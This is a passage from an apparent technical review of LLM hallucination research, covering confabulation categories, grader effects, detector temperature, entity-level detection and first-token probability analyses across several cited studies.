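Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, study these persistent errors by varying the question's wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. If the model answers correctly under any variation, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If it gives a confident wrong answer under every variation, they call the error a confabulation. If it never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty at least once, for example by saying "I don't know", they put the error in a separate category.

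One study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. When the instructions allowed the models to answer "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the errors. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations on average, with wide variation between detectors. They also gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. A benchmark that counts "I don't know" as a hallucination can therefore make a detector look good for flagging answers that already express uncertainty.

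The grader affects these categories too. If a model always writes "NYC" and the answer key accepts only "New York City", every rewording will seem to fail, and a correct answer will look like the most persistent kind of hallucination. Accidental matches have the opposite effect, because a single one reclassifies a confabulation as a semantic illusion. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, about 10% of confabulations will change category after ten attempts and 26% after thirty. Kim and colleagues recommend about ten rewordings, which limits this error but doesn't remove it.

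### The best temperature for a detector

A detector that relies on disagreement needs the answers to vary, so one might expect a higher temperature to help. *From Tokens to Semantics* tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 with classifiers that combine disagreement and token probabilities. The effect on their average ranking scores depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1.2 |
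|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, questions with several valid answers | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.63 | 0.71 |

On HotpotQA, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, so the classifiers had more disagreement to use. On AmbigQA, disagreement often doesn't mean that any of the answers are wrong. For example, the accepted answers to a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the place. The classifiers did best on AmbigQA at the temperature where the answers agreed most often.

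Each dataset had only about 200 questions, so chance may account for part of the difference. Still, we have no good reason to assume that one temperature suits every detector. A tester who has labelled questions can use some to choose the temperature and others to measure the detector. This isn't possible on the many commercial models that no longer accept a temperature setting.

### Detectors that flag too many entities

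A long answer may contain both correct and false names, so a detector is more useful if it can mark which words are wrong. In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled 18,785 entities in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, and 15% of the entities were hallucinations. They use "entity" more broadly than this reference does, to include phrases such as "strategic thinking". They tested five detection scores with each of 17 models.

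Scores based only on the probabilities of individual tokens flagged too many correct entities as hallucinations, probably because a correct name can be improbable when several other names or facts would also fit. The 17 models were also reading GPT-3.5's text rather than their own, so they may have assigned its phrasing a low probability even where the facts were right.

In biographies where fewer than 10% of the entities were hallucinations, every method had an F1 score of about 0.2. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags:

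F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Flagging every entity in these biographies gives a recall of 1 and a precision below 0.1, so F1 can be as high as 0.18. The detectors were therefore only slightly better than flagging everything.

A method called SAR raised fewer false alarms but missed more hallucinations. SAR gives a token more weight if removing that token changes the meaning of the sentence. Removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" from "Santa Cruz" changes little because the other word remains, so both get a low weight. Leave-one-out scores fail in the same way when two words give the same clue.

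### Was the right answer already available?

If a model divides its probability among several names for the right answer, a wrong answer with a single name can be more probable than any one of them. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin one of its accepted names, including "Saint", "C" and "St", had a combined probability of 50%, but none had more than 24%. Greedy decoding chose "Mos", which had 31%.

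Yeom and colleagues added up these first-token probabilities for trivia questions and counted the right answer as available if the total was at least 20%. Across nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, the right answer was available in 16% to 47% of hallucinations, and the share rose with model size. Raising the cutoff from 10% to 40% lowered the share for Llama 3.1 70B from 54% to 37%.

These figures probably overstate how often the models had the right answer available. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", all the probability of "Adam" counts as support for Smith, even if the model never favoured him. In about 80% of the cases, the model likewise chose a first token that fitted an accepted name and then produced an answer scored as wrong. The clearer cases, in which it chose some other first token despite the high total probability of the accepted ones,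 made up only 3% to 10% of hallucinations.

The labels may also be wrong. Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained none of the accepted names. About 500 of Llama 3.1 70B's supposed hallucinations, or 30%, matched the first two tokens of an accepted name. The paper's example is "George Washington Carver" given for George Washington, but its own rule would mark that answer correct because it contains the accepted name. Some of the real cases may be correct answers in a form missing from the list, such as "New York" when the list has only "New York City". Larger models know more answers and could produce more of these, which might explain part of the rise with model size. Checking this would require reading the answers.

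Yeom and colleagues also tried adding up the probabilities of different names for the same answer before choosing an answer. For the two largest instruction-tuned models, this corrected only about 2% of the clearer cases. The paper's main text says that the right answer had as much total probability in these cases as in comparable correct answers. Its appendix contradicts this for Qwen3.5 9B, with averages of about 26% for the failures and 79% for the correct answers. In most of the clearer cases, the model gave the right answer some probability but gave a wrong one more, even when the names were combined.
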